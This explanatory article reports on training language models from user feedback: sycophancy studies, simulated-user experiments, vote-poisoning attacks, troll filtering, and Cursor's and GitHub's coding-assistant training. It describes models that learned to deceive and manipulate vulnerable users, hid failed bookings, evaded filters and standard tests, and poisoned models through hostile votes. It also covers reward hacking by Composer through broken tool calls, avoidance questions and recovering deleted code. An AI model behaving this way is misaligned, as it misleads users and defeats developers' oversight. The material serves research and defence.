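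Other evidence, however, suggests that models have become more inclined to agree with users. A Russian news report, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), describes a Stanford study of documented weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. Differences between the tests may explain part of the contradiction, since a model can stop endorsing delusions and false facts but still side too readily with the user in a quarrel.

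## Experiments with users who can be misled and users who mislead

The flattery in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o was widespread enough for users to notice within two days. A model that misled only a few people would be harder to catch. Training on paid raters' judgements is less likely to produce such a model, because the model usually has no information about the raters and can't adapt to one person's weaknesses, whereas users' messages reveal a lot about them. A company can also screen its raters and dismiss those who give false answers, but anyone with an account can vote on a chatbot's replies.

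### Four settings with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when users approve of replies that mislead or harm them. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write roughly 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
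|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Asking whether to try something risky | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

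A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. To imitate users who rarely give feedback, the researchers counted only the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They tuned the policy on these with KTO, which can learn from individual likes and dislikes. The tuned policy then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

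The policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It behaved well at first, apart from some of its advice on risky choices, but picked up harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Nobody had instructed it to deceive. Some replies happened to be slightly more encouraging and got higher ratings, so each round started from a more encouraging model. Google's Gemma models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

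In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but only the model received the error message. Simulated users tended to give a low rating when a reply mentioned the error, so the model learned to report a successful booking. Users don't have to be gullible for this to happen, because they can't lower their rating for a lie they haven't discovered yet.

### Two users in a hundred

Many people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist than approval of a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Most users rated sound advice higher. The others rated encouragement of the habit higher, and the model received notes about them that mentioned a trait such as being gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this second, vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage their habits while behaving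 properly with everyone else.

Some invented ratings show why training leads there and why an average hides it.

| The model's behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower the average rating, so training strongly rewards the model for telling the groups apart. Once it can, misleading the vulnerable users raises the average by 0.1 points. A company that looked only at this figure would see a slight improvement and release the new version.

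Reading a sample of conversations may not help much either. If the model encourages the habit in 90% of its conversations with vulnerable users, 1.8% of all conversations in this setting are harmful. In a general chatbot, perhaps one conversation in fifty concerns such a habit, which brings the rate down to 0.036%. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations then has a 70% chance of finding no harmful ones.

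The word "gullible" in the notes may have made vulnerable users too easy for the model to identify, so the researchers replaced it with other cues in follow-up tests where half of the users were vulnerable. When vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to mislead vulnerable users even faster. When both groups opened with the same messages, the model had to work out during the conversation which users were vulnerable. It made more mistakes, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

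### What the safeguards and tests missed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing existing safety data, including Anthropic's comparisons of harmless and harmful replies, into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training set.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a list of principles and one that used a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the behaviour became subtler. The policy stopped inventing successful bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter still let many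 of these conversations through, even though it had access to the error messages and its instructions specified that hiding them from the user was deception.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss how many acceptable replies together shift the model.

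Standard tests also detected little of the harmful behavior. Two were sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues. One measures whether a user's guess changes the model's answer to a quiz question, and the other measures whether the model praises a poem or an argument more when the user likes it. A third test checked for toxic language. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and there was no difference when 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the model still encouraged harmful habits, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the safeguard had worked.

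Questioning the model was no more revealing. When asked in general terms, one version that encouraged drug use by vulnerable users answered that recommending drugs was never excusable. The researchers also had it write out its reasoning before it replied. The written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a search for openly malicious reasoning would have missed most cases. Written reasoning may also not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

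Security researchers call behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue a backdoor. Normally an attacker plants it, but here ordinary training on approval produced one. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the same kinds of prompts the model saw in training, since other prompts may not contain the cue. A language model could recognize the cruder cases in these replies, though only the company that holds the conversations can run this check. Comparing groups of users would also help, because in the example above the vulnerable users' average jumps from 4 to 9. But the company has to know which groups to compare, and judging by the test with favourite colours, the cue could be almost anything. Researchers have started to work on dedicated tests. For example, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable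 users of assistants.

### How realistic were the users?

The main objection is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues decided which replies the vulnerable users would like, so the experiment shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how many real users would give it. They concede that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as is a setting where harmful choices reliably lead to pleasant experiences.

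The simulation also produced far more relevant feedback than a real product would. Assume again that 2% of users are vulnerable and that one message in fifty concerns a harmful habit. Then 400 of every million messages come from vulnerable users and concern such habits. If people react to 0.1% of replies, as with Meta AI's hearts, the company can expect less than one reaction to those 400. It would need a billion messages to collect 400 reactions. A small company would therefore have almost no direct examples to teach a model this behaviour, though one of the largest might have enough. A model might also learn the behaviour elsewhere and carry it over. For example, the policy tuned to give advice on risky choices consistently lied when given the booking tasks.

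Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show that such manipulation can emerge, not to measure how common it is. The result matters if a small minority of users sometimes approve of harmful replies. A trial with real people would be expensive and would expose vulnerable users to dangerous advice. Williams and colleagues also point to the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which tuned models misled real readers and programmers about whether the models' output was correct.

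At least some of the feedback that Williams and colleagues simulated also comes from real users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Claude users, focusing on conversations with "disempowerment potential", a risk that the assistant would weaken the person's own judgement or control. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general, and the pattern was consistent across subjects. The comparison covers only people who chose to rate, and a thumbs up may reflect how much they needed help. It also doesn't show that a model trained on these ratings would learn to single out the people who give them.

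Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimize for user feedback, including Chai. They think Chai's training for engagement could have contributed, but they can't test this because they have no access to the models.

### Votes in bad faith

The simulated users gave sincere ratings, but other people may vote for a reply because they want the model to repeat something false. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who, like any other user, can write prompts and vote on the replies but can't edit the replies or the training data. They simulated the votes, mixed them with ordinary preference data and tuned small open models on the combined data.

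In a training set of 2,000 examples, 200 hostile ones were enough to change how the model answered people uninvolved in the attack. When choosing between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. After a similar attack on its programming, 60% of its solutions contained a particular security flaw. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the attack.

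In the test with financial news, 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones produced the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile votes matters more than their share. They explain that hostile votes all train the model towards the same claim, while most ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. An obscure subject is therefore easier to attack than one that many people ask about.

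The results are much weaker for open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use. Without two statements to choose from, the model went back to its old answers about the invented animal and the financial news in all the smaller tests. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, it repeated the false claim only 16% of the time. The security flaw was an exception, probably because the model could already write insecure code and training only had to make it do so more often. The effect was also smaller with DPO, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, although the researchers describe this as comparable to KTO.

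The models had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers could not test the safeguards that companies apply to their own products. They told major providers about the weakness before publishing. Theory doesn't settle how many votes an attacker would need. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading a model by adding false comparisons to a fixed dataset may take a large number of them. *LLM Hypnosis* establishes that votes can change more than a model's tone, so a company that trains on them has to protect the model's facts and code as well.

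### Limits on each user's influence

The simplest defence is to cap the number of votes from one account, much as OpenAI kept at most 200 prompts per customer for InstructGPT. With a limit of ten, somebody who wants to cast 100 hostile votes needs ten accounts. A cap makes an attack harder but doesn't stop a person who can open accounts freely.

The cap also discards honest votes from the most active users. Suppose 950 people vote twice each and 50 enthusiasts vote 100 times each, for 6,900 votes in total. A limit of ten votes per person leaves 2,400, so the company loses 65% of its data. It loses a smaller share of the information, because one person's votes tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.02, 100 votes from one person carry as much information as about 34 independent votes, and ten carry as much as about 8.5. But the enthusiasts may be the only people who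 ask about some subjects, and the cap would then leave the company with little feedback on those.

A cap does nothing for users who can be misled. Each of them may vote only once, and they mean what they say.

A company can also change the training method to account for some false votes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization* develops versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed preferences, including ones an attacker has chosen. Earlier methods for training on stored comparisons mostly assumed random mistakes, which partly cancel out. This approach keeps everyone's votes, but a method that gives less weight to a small set of unusual preferences may also learn less from an honest minority.

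### Separating helpers from trolls

Meta worked on identifying hostile contributors when it opened BlenderBot 3, an early chatbot, to the American public in August 2022. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, divided users into helpers and trolls. In their test, a small model learned from users' labels whether messages were safe or unsafe. Real people had written the messages, but the researchers simulated the trolls by changing labels.

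Their filters split the data into parts and predict each label with a model trained on the other parts. If the user's label differs from the prediction, the filter flags it. The filter can then remove individual flagged labels, remove users with too many of them, or do both. The table shows how often the final model was wrong about new messages. In the last two columns, half of the users were trolls.

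| Filter | All users honest | Trolls reverse 80% of their labels | Trolls send only disguised unsafe messages and call them safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Removes suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Removes suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Removes both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both worked best against ordinary trolls, but it also discarded many correct labels. It found 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false. In a set of 200 labels with 80 false ones, it would remove about 123, including 57 of the 120 correct ones. Filtering still helped because the trolls did so much damage. When everybody was honest, the same filter slightly increased the error rate.

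A gentler version gives each label a score that combines the label with its author's record:

score = α · (model's probability for this label) + (1 − α) · (average probability for the user's other labels)

Suppose α is 0.5 and the filter removes labels that score below 0.5. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.3 and the user's other labels average 0.9, the label scores 0.6 and stays. The same label from a user whose other labels average 0.2 scores 0.25, so the filter removes it. A trusted user can therefore occasionally contradict the model, which is necessary for the model to learn anything new. This version did no harm when all users were honest and reduced the error from ordinary trolls to 15%.

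No filter worked against the trolls in the last column, and most made the result worse. These trolls sent unsafe messages without obvious bad language and always labelled them safe. Nobody supplied correct labels for similar messages, so a filter that compares users with a model had nothing to compare them with. An attack on an obscure subject, like the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, creates much the same difficulty.

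The real BlenderBot 3 data was less hostile than the simulation. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) reports that about 30% of participants tried to provoke the chatbot or sent toxic messages, but much of their feedback was sincere. Crowdworkers rated 81% of the replies these participants liked as good, compared with 92% in normal conversations. They agreed with provocative users' complaints that a reply was off topic slightly more often than with the same complaints from other users. Hostile conversations supplied about a fifth of all reactions, so discarding them would have lost a good deal of honest feedback.

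Xu and colleagues instead removed users whose votes often disagreed with a model's predictions. This raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on user votes from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 judgements by crowdworkers reached 88.8%, although users had supplied about four times as many judgements. Combining the two sources gave 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because their judgements also served as the correct answers in the test. Even so, filtering closed only a small part of the gap between users and a supervised workforce.

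### Checks on claims and delayed release

A company can also examine what the model would learn from a vote. Tuning on a liked reply makes all of its words more likely, including any factual claims, even if the user only liked the tone. Before training, a program could hold back liked replies with claims that the current model wouldn't normally make until someone checks those claims against a reliable source. For code, it could run a security scanner. After training, the company could ask the old and new versions the same factual questions and investigate any answers that changed.

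These checks can block honest corrections. Suppose the shoe shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, and customers press thumbs up when the chatbot gives the new figure. A program that compares replies with the old rules would reject these correct votes. The company can hold such votes until someone checks them, but this is slow and expensive for subjects where no reliable source exists. If the company uses votes only to improve tone, which Han and colleagues thought was the best use of heart reactions, it loses less by excluding replies with new claims.

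These checks take time, so they work best when there is a delay between collecting votes and releasing a new model. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta intended the chatbot to keep learning from its conversations in successive large batches instead of while people were using it. Training in batches lets staff look for sudden bursts of similar votes, compare the new version with the old one and withhold the new one if something is wrong.

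A delay makes votes less useful, even if none are discarded, because preference data go out of date. Honest complaints also take longer to have an effect, so users keep encountering faults they have already reported.

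## Cursor: training on what programmers accept and keep

Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, cut the delay between a user's reaction and the next version of a model to a few hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company did this for Tab, its autocomplete feature. Whenever programmers type a character or move the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key.

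In September 2025, Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Every suggestion shown provides feedback because programmers either accept it or don't, whereas users seldom reacted to Meta AI's messages with a heart. Programmers also accept suggestions because they want the code, without thinking about feedback.

### When to suggest nothing

A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, and sometimes the code so far doesn't contain enough information to predict what comes next. In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, an earlier coding assistant, had a separate filter for such cases. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to suggest nothing, so it included that choice in the reward.

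In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average:

expected reward = 0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only if p is more than 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so silence is better. The threshold depends only on the two rewards:

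threshold = penalty for a rejection ÷ (reward for an acceptance + penalty for a rejection)

Raising the penalty to 0.75 would move the threshold to 50%. Cursor doesn't need a separate model that estimates p, because training favours whichever behaviour earns more reward. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and continue there.

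The example doesn't explain why 25% would be the right threshold. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive one from the programmer's time:

threshold = (time to read the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) ÷ (time to write the code by hand − time to edit an accepted suggestion)

Suppose a suggestion appears at once and takes 3 seconds to read. Writing the code would take 20 seconds, and editing an accepted suggestion takes 8. The threshold is then 3 / (20 − 8), or 25%. If writing the code would take a minute, the threshold drops to about 6%, so a fixed limit of 25% would hide long suggestions that are worth reading. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Microsoft, couldn't apply the full formula. Their best estimate of reading time from usage records was hardly better than assuming the same time for every suggestion,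 so they used the probability of acceptance instead.

### Policy gradients and fresh data

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they earn high rewards and less likely if they earn low ones. The model acts partly at random, so that it tries different things in similar situations. After each action, training adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to:

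R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a given s)

Here s is the situation (the state of the programmer's code), a is the action, R is the reward, and π(a given s) is the probability the model gives that action. ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. Training moves them in that direction when the reward is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

If Tab shows one kind of suggestion 100 times and programmers accept it 10 times, the rewards add up to 10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25 = −15, so the model will make such suggestions less often. With 40 acceptances, the total is +15 and the model will make them more often. Showing nothing has a reward of 0 and causes no adjustment itself, but it still becomes more likely whenever training makes a suggestion less likely, because the probabilities of all the possible actions add up to 1.

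A theorem guarantees that, on average, these adjustments point in the direction that raises the expected reward, but only if the actions come from the version being trained. After one update, every recorded action comes from the previous version. The old records contain many suggestions that the new version has stopped making and few that it has started making. A developer can weight the old actions to compensate, much as Joachims and colleagues weighted clicks, but the weights become enormous for actions that the old version rarely took. Cursor instead sends each new version to users and collects new reactions. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours per step, during which Tab received about 25 to 33 million requests.

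Even fresh data have gaps. If Tab never suggests anything in a certain situation, programmers have nothing to accept or reject there, so the data can't show that they would now welcome a suggestion. Search engines likewise get no feedback on pages that nobody sees.

### Fewer interruptions

Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher accept rate. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25 of them. The new one would show 79, and programmers would accept 32% of those, or about 25 again. The number of useless suggestions would fall from 75 to 54, so the benefit is mostly fewer interruptions. Jain gives neither the actual accept rates nor a margin of error.

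The accept rate can also rise while programmers lose suggestions they would have used. Mozannar and colleagues had usage records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who accepted 22.5% of Copilot's suggestions in the test data. The researchers calculated what would have happened if a filter had hidden the least promising 52.9% of suggestions, of which the programmers had rejected 91.3%. Out of 1,000 suggestions, the filter would have hidden 529, including 46 of the 225 that programmers had accepted, or about a fifth. Programmers had accepted 179 of the remaining 471, so the accept rate would have risen to 38%. (The researchers give 45.6%, because their formula subtracts too few of the hidden acceptances.)

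### GitHub's grader

Microsoft's GitHub trained a similar feature, "next edit suggestions", without using live reactions as the reward. It first trained a model on pull requests, finished changes that programmers submit for review. That model avoided changing unfinished code so often that it did worse than a model without this training. Pull requests leave out the intermediate edits and their order, and they contain almost no cases where the right action is to do nothing. GitHub then recorded editing sessions of volunteers on its staff and fine-tuned a model on those. A small amount of carefully selected data worked better than a larger, less selective collection.

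This taught the model what good suggestions look like, but not bad ones. For that, GitHub used reinforcement learning with an LLM judge that grades suggestions against written criteria, including how easy the change is to read on screen. Staff regularly study the model's output and add criteria when they notice new kinds of unhelpful edits. The judge can score suggestions even when the programmer's actual next edit is unknown, so GitHub can train on much more data.

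GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, runs them on stored test cases, has engineers use them in their daily work, and tests the best on users in an A/B test just before release. The last column of this table multiplies the two reported changes, assuming that both models had the same number of opportunities to make a suggestion.

| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions |
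|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |

GitHub's May and November releases changed in almost the same way as Cursor's Tab, so these results aren't evidence that training on live reactions produces a better model. The comparison is rough because the products and the older models differ, and each company measured its own results. But live training is faster. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer and none was good enough to replace the May model, so its users waited until November for an improvement.

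The grader also lets GitHub decide what counts as helpful when users disagree. Some programmers complained that the feature made suggestions too readily, while others wanted them constantly. GitHub has kept one default and added settings, and it is exploring a version that adapts to how each person accepts, dismisses or ignores suggestions.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

Tab suggests the next edit. Composer, Cursor's agent, carries out whole tasks that the user describes, reading and changing files and running commands. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor had begun to train Composer on users' reactions as well.

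Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, which are copies of software projects where the agent can work without a user. Jackson and colleagues consider this very effective because a computer is easy to simulate. The user is much harder to simulate. Training on live use avoids the risk that a model trained with a poorly simulated user will behave badly with real people.

Software in the editor converts users' actions into signals. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from conversations with the current version, turns the signals into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version on stored tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy (produced by the same version that is being updated) or nearly so. Each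 update still needs a large batch, because individual reactions don't reliably show what users want.

Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reports three changes.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

If 80% of edits stayed in the code before, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise this to 81.8%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rates, the number of users, the margins of error or how long an edit has to last. The reward is also based partly on edits and users' responses, so better results on related measures partly just confirm that the training worked. The same is true of the thumbs ratings in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o.

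Frequent releases rely heavily on automatic tests. If each version were 0.1% worse than the last, a test would be unlikely to detect the change, but after a week of five-hour cycles the model would be about 3% worse. Comparing each candidate with a version from a month earlier would reveal such a decline. A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for the hands-on testing that raised doubts about the GPT-4o update.

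### Two loopholes in the reward

Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor originally threw out training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so a broken call could never receive a negative reward, though throwing them out seems reasonable because a broken call shows little about the quality of the code.

Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. On a task that Composer completes 30% of the time, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. Cursor originally dropped examples with broken calls from the data, so a broken call carried no penalty. Training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, which shifted some of the probability to broken calls, and Composer began to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues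 don't explain how the team discovered the problem.

The other loophole was asking clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. It learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. Users often want this. If a programmer at the shoe shop asks for a longer refund period without giving the number of days, Composer should ask. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing, no matter how many questions Composer had already asked. The share of responses with edits began to fall, and would have fallen steeply without a correction. The team was monitoring that share, so it noticed the drop and changed the reward until the share was stable. It hasn't published the new rule.

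Both loopholes gave a reward of zero for avoiding the work. Tab's reward is deliberately zero when it suggests nothing, because a programmer who is typing has not asked for anything and loses nothing if no suggestion appears. Composer's users have made a request, so an unnecessary question or a broken command is a failure.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their task done and object when it isn't, so every attempted hack works like a bug report. This is plausible for faults that users can see, such as the model asking a question instead of making an edit, but less reassuring for faults they overlook. A programmer can't object to a security flaw that nobody has found, just as the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' work couldn't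 object to false booking confirmations.

### Learning from corrections

The code a programmer writes after rejecting a suggestion shows what they wanted instead, which the rejection alone does not. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this code to train the autocomplete model in CodeBuddy, a product of the Chinese company Tencent.

Suppose a programmer at the shoe shop is writing a rule that allows refunds up to and including day 30. The model suggests "days < 30", which would refuse refunds on day 30. She accepts the suggestion and changes it to "days <= 30". A system that rewards acceptance counts the faulty suggestion as a success. Echo instead stores the corrected line as the answer the model should have given.

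To find that answer, Echo records the text immediately before and after the cursor when the suggestion is made. It tracks the document until the programmer switches files or edits either passage, then takes the text between them. The programmer may have written much more by then, so a language model trims the text to the piece that was needed at the time, such as one line or one function call. Further checks remove code with errors, passwords or signs of malicious intent. Echo also keeps some cases where the right answer was no code, about one for every ten others in a dataset of 50,000. With too many of these, the model became less likely to suggest anything.

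The model then learns by supervised fine-tuning, so Echo turns user signals back into labels, written by people doing their jobs rather than following annotation instructions. The model learns the right answer as well as that its own was wrong, and it can also learn from code that programmers wrote after ignoring a suggestion.

Among Tencent Cloud's programmers, the accept rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, a relative gain of 39%. The share of all new code that came from the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, a relative gain of only 9%, so the model probably made fewer or shorter suggestions. Among users outside the company, the accept rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6% and the share of code from 36.1% to 40.6%. Dong and colleagues work on the product, and they don't describe the main comparisons as randomized, so other changes over those months may account for part of the gain.

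### Is kept code good code?

Neither Cursor nor Tencent reports whether its tuned models led to fewer bugs, fewer security flaws or code that was easier to maintain. Mozannar and colleagues, who were independent of Cursor but not of Microsoft's Copilot, give one reason to doubt that accepted code is the most useful code. If each line of a five-line suggestion has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole suggestion has only a 33% chance of being right. A system that maximized the probability of acceptance would offer only the first line, even if all five would save the programmer more time.

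They tested this by training a model to predict acceptance from the Copilot records. The model then scored every possible opening of the correct solutions to 164 programming problems, from the first token to the complete code. When the programmer had already written a line or more, the highest score went to an opening from the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems, and to the first token alone in at least 40. When the program contained only a description of the task, the model did not favor short openings in this way. The result may not apply to Cursor, because the model had seen only Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with, and Cursor's reward takes account of size. However, the researchers warn that the accept rate stops being a good measure once a company aims for it.

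Rejections are also ambiguous, because a programmer who is busy with something else may ignore a good suggestion. In a smaller study with 21 programmers, the same researchers correctly predicted 62% of reactions to suggestions from usage records alone, and 84% when they also knew what the programmer was doing at the time, such as thinking or reading documentation.

Persistence is a stricter test than acceptance, because code that somebody accepts and then deletes doesn't count. But programmers keep faults that they don't notice, and the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment missed many. If the shoe shop's programmer overlooked the error in "days < 30", the line would stay and count in the model's favour until a customer complained on day 30. Kept code may also be a quick fix that its author means to replace. Dong and colleagues call this a "compromise" and want an automatic quality check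 to separate such code from good solutions.

Most of these problems take longer to appear than a training cycle lasts. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, but a bug may surface a month later, after as many as 144 newer versions have replaced the one that wrote it. Cursor could keep a random group of users on one version for several months and count the bugs in their code, but those users would miss later improvements. Longer tasks may help a little. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours without supervision, so users will give feedback less often but will judge a complete result.

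### What Cursor does now

Cursor's later announcements put more emphasis on other kinds of training. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, doesn't mention live reactions. It describes training on 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous version. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working project, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the project's tests pass. These tasks had loopholes too. Composer once recovered deleted code from a leftover temporary file instead of working it out, which Cursor discovered through automatic monitoring.

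Composer 2.5 also learned from written hints. When a task takes hundreds of tool calls, one reward at the end is weak evidence about which call was a mistake. If Composer called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the training software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and calculated what the model would have done after seeing it. Training then moved the model, for that step only, towards behaving that way without the reminder. Cursor also used such hints for coding style and communication, so the company's judgement determined what counted as an improvement.

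Users' data remain important, but in a slower training process. The AI company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Cursor and SpaceXAI trained the model jointly on trillions of tokens, including records of how programmers work with their code and with agents. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August and merged the teams that develop models. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November. It is unclear whether any of the editor's models still go through the five-hour cycle.

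## Ordinary conversation as feedback

Programmers accept or reject every suggestion a code editor shows them, but chatbot users rarely press a feedback button. Many of them write back instead. Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's chatbot about her leaking boots and gets a paragraph on how to wax them. She replies, "No, I asked whether you'll repair them." From her reply, the shop can learn both that the answer missed the point and what it should have covered. From a thumbs down, it would learn only that the answer missed the point.

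### Five kinds of reply

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such remarks into five categories. One author read 300 conversations from a public collection of chats on the Chatbot Arena website, all with at least one follow-up message. After the team excluded offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, containing 101 cases of feedback. The examples in the table come from the imaginary shoe shop.

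| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "What can I do about boots that leak?" (asked again in new words) | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I bought them in May, not March." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure the repair is free?" | 24 |
| Praise or thanks | "Great, that worked." | 9 |

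About a third of the 223 conversations contained at least one such remark. Users rarely say thanks, probably because, unlike a correction, it can't get them a better answer. The count excludes conversations in which the user asked one question and left, which make up about two-thirds of the million conversations in the full collection.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study led from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted messages instead. They had GPT-4o classify users' messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, users retried an earlier request and gave feedback, while 1.3% of the messages were praise. After the fifth turn, the share of retries with feedback rose to 83%, presumably because most satisfied users had left by then.

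### Finding the feedback

To search the whole Chatbot Arena collection, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model the definitions of the five categories and told it to copy out every remark that fitted one. A short program then removed any remark that didn't appear in the user's own messages. On the conversations the researchers had read themselves, the model returned 134 remarks, of which 58 were among the 101 real cases, so more than half of what it found was wrong and it missed 43 cases. Some of the errors were debatable, such as a follow-up question that may imply the first answer was incomplete. The method depended on the categories. When the researchers instead asked for any sign of how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched a real case.

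The search produced about 174,000 examples, with roughly 15 complaints for every expression of thanks. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model without chat training, on about 8,400 replies that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to the original's 78% of the time, but it also preferred the answers of a copy trained on random replies from the same collection 75% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating chatbot replies of any kind rather than from selecting praised ones. Training on complaints as well, with KTO, raised the 78% figure to 79%.

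### From a complaint to a training example

Jin and colleagues turn a complaint into a preference pair. A language model reads the conversation, including the complaint, and rewrites the earlier answer. The rewrite becomes the chosen answer to the original request, and the old answer becomes the rejected one. In the shoe shop, the chosen reply would explain the free repair, and the rejected one would explain how to wax the boots. Because following a complaint can make an answer worse, the researchers discard rewrites that a reward model scores below the original. They then train on the remaining pairs with DPO, adding a short summary of the user's preferences to each prompt.

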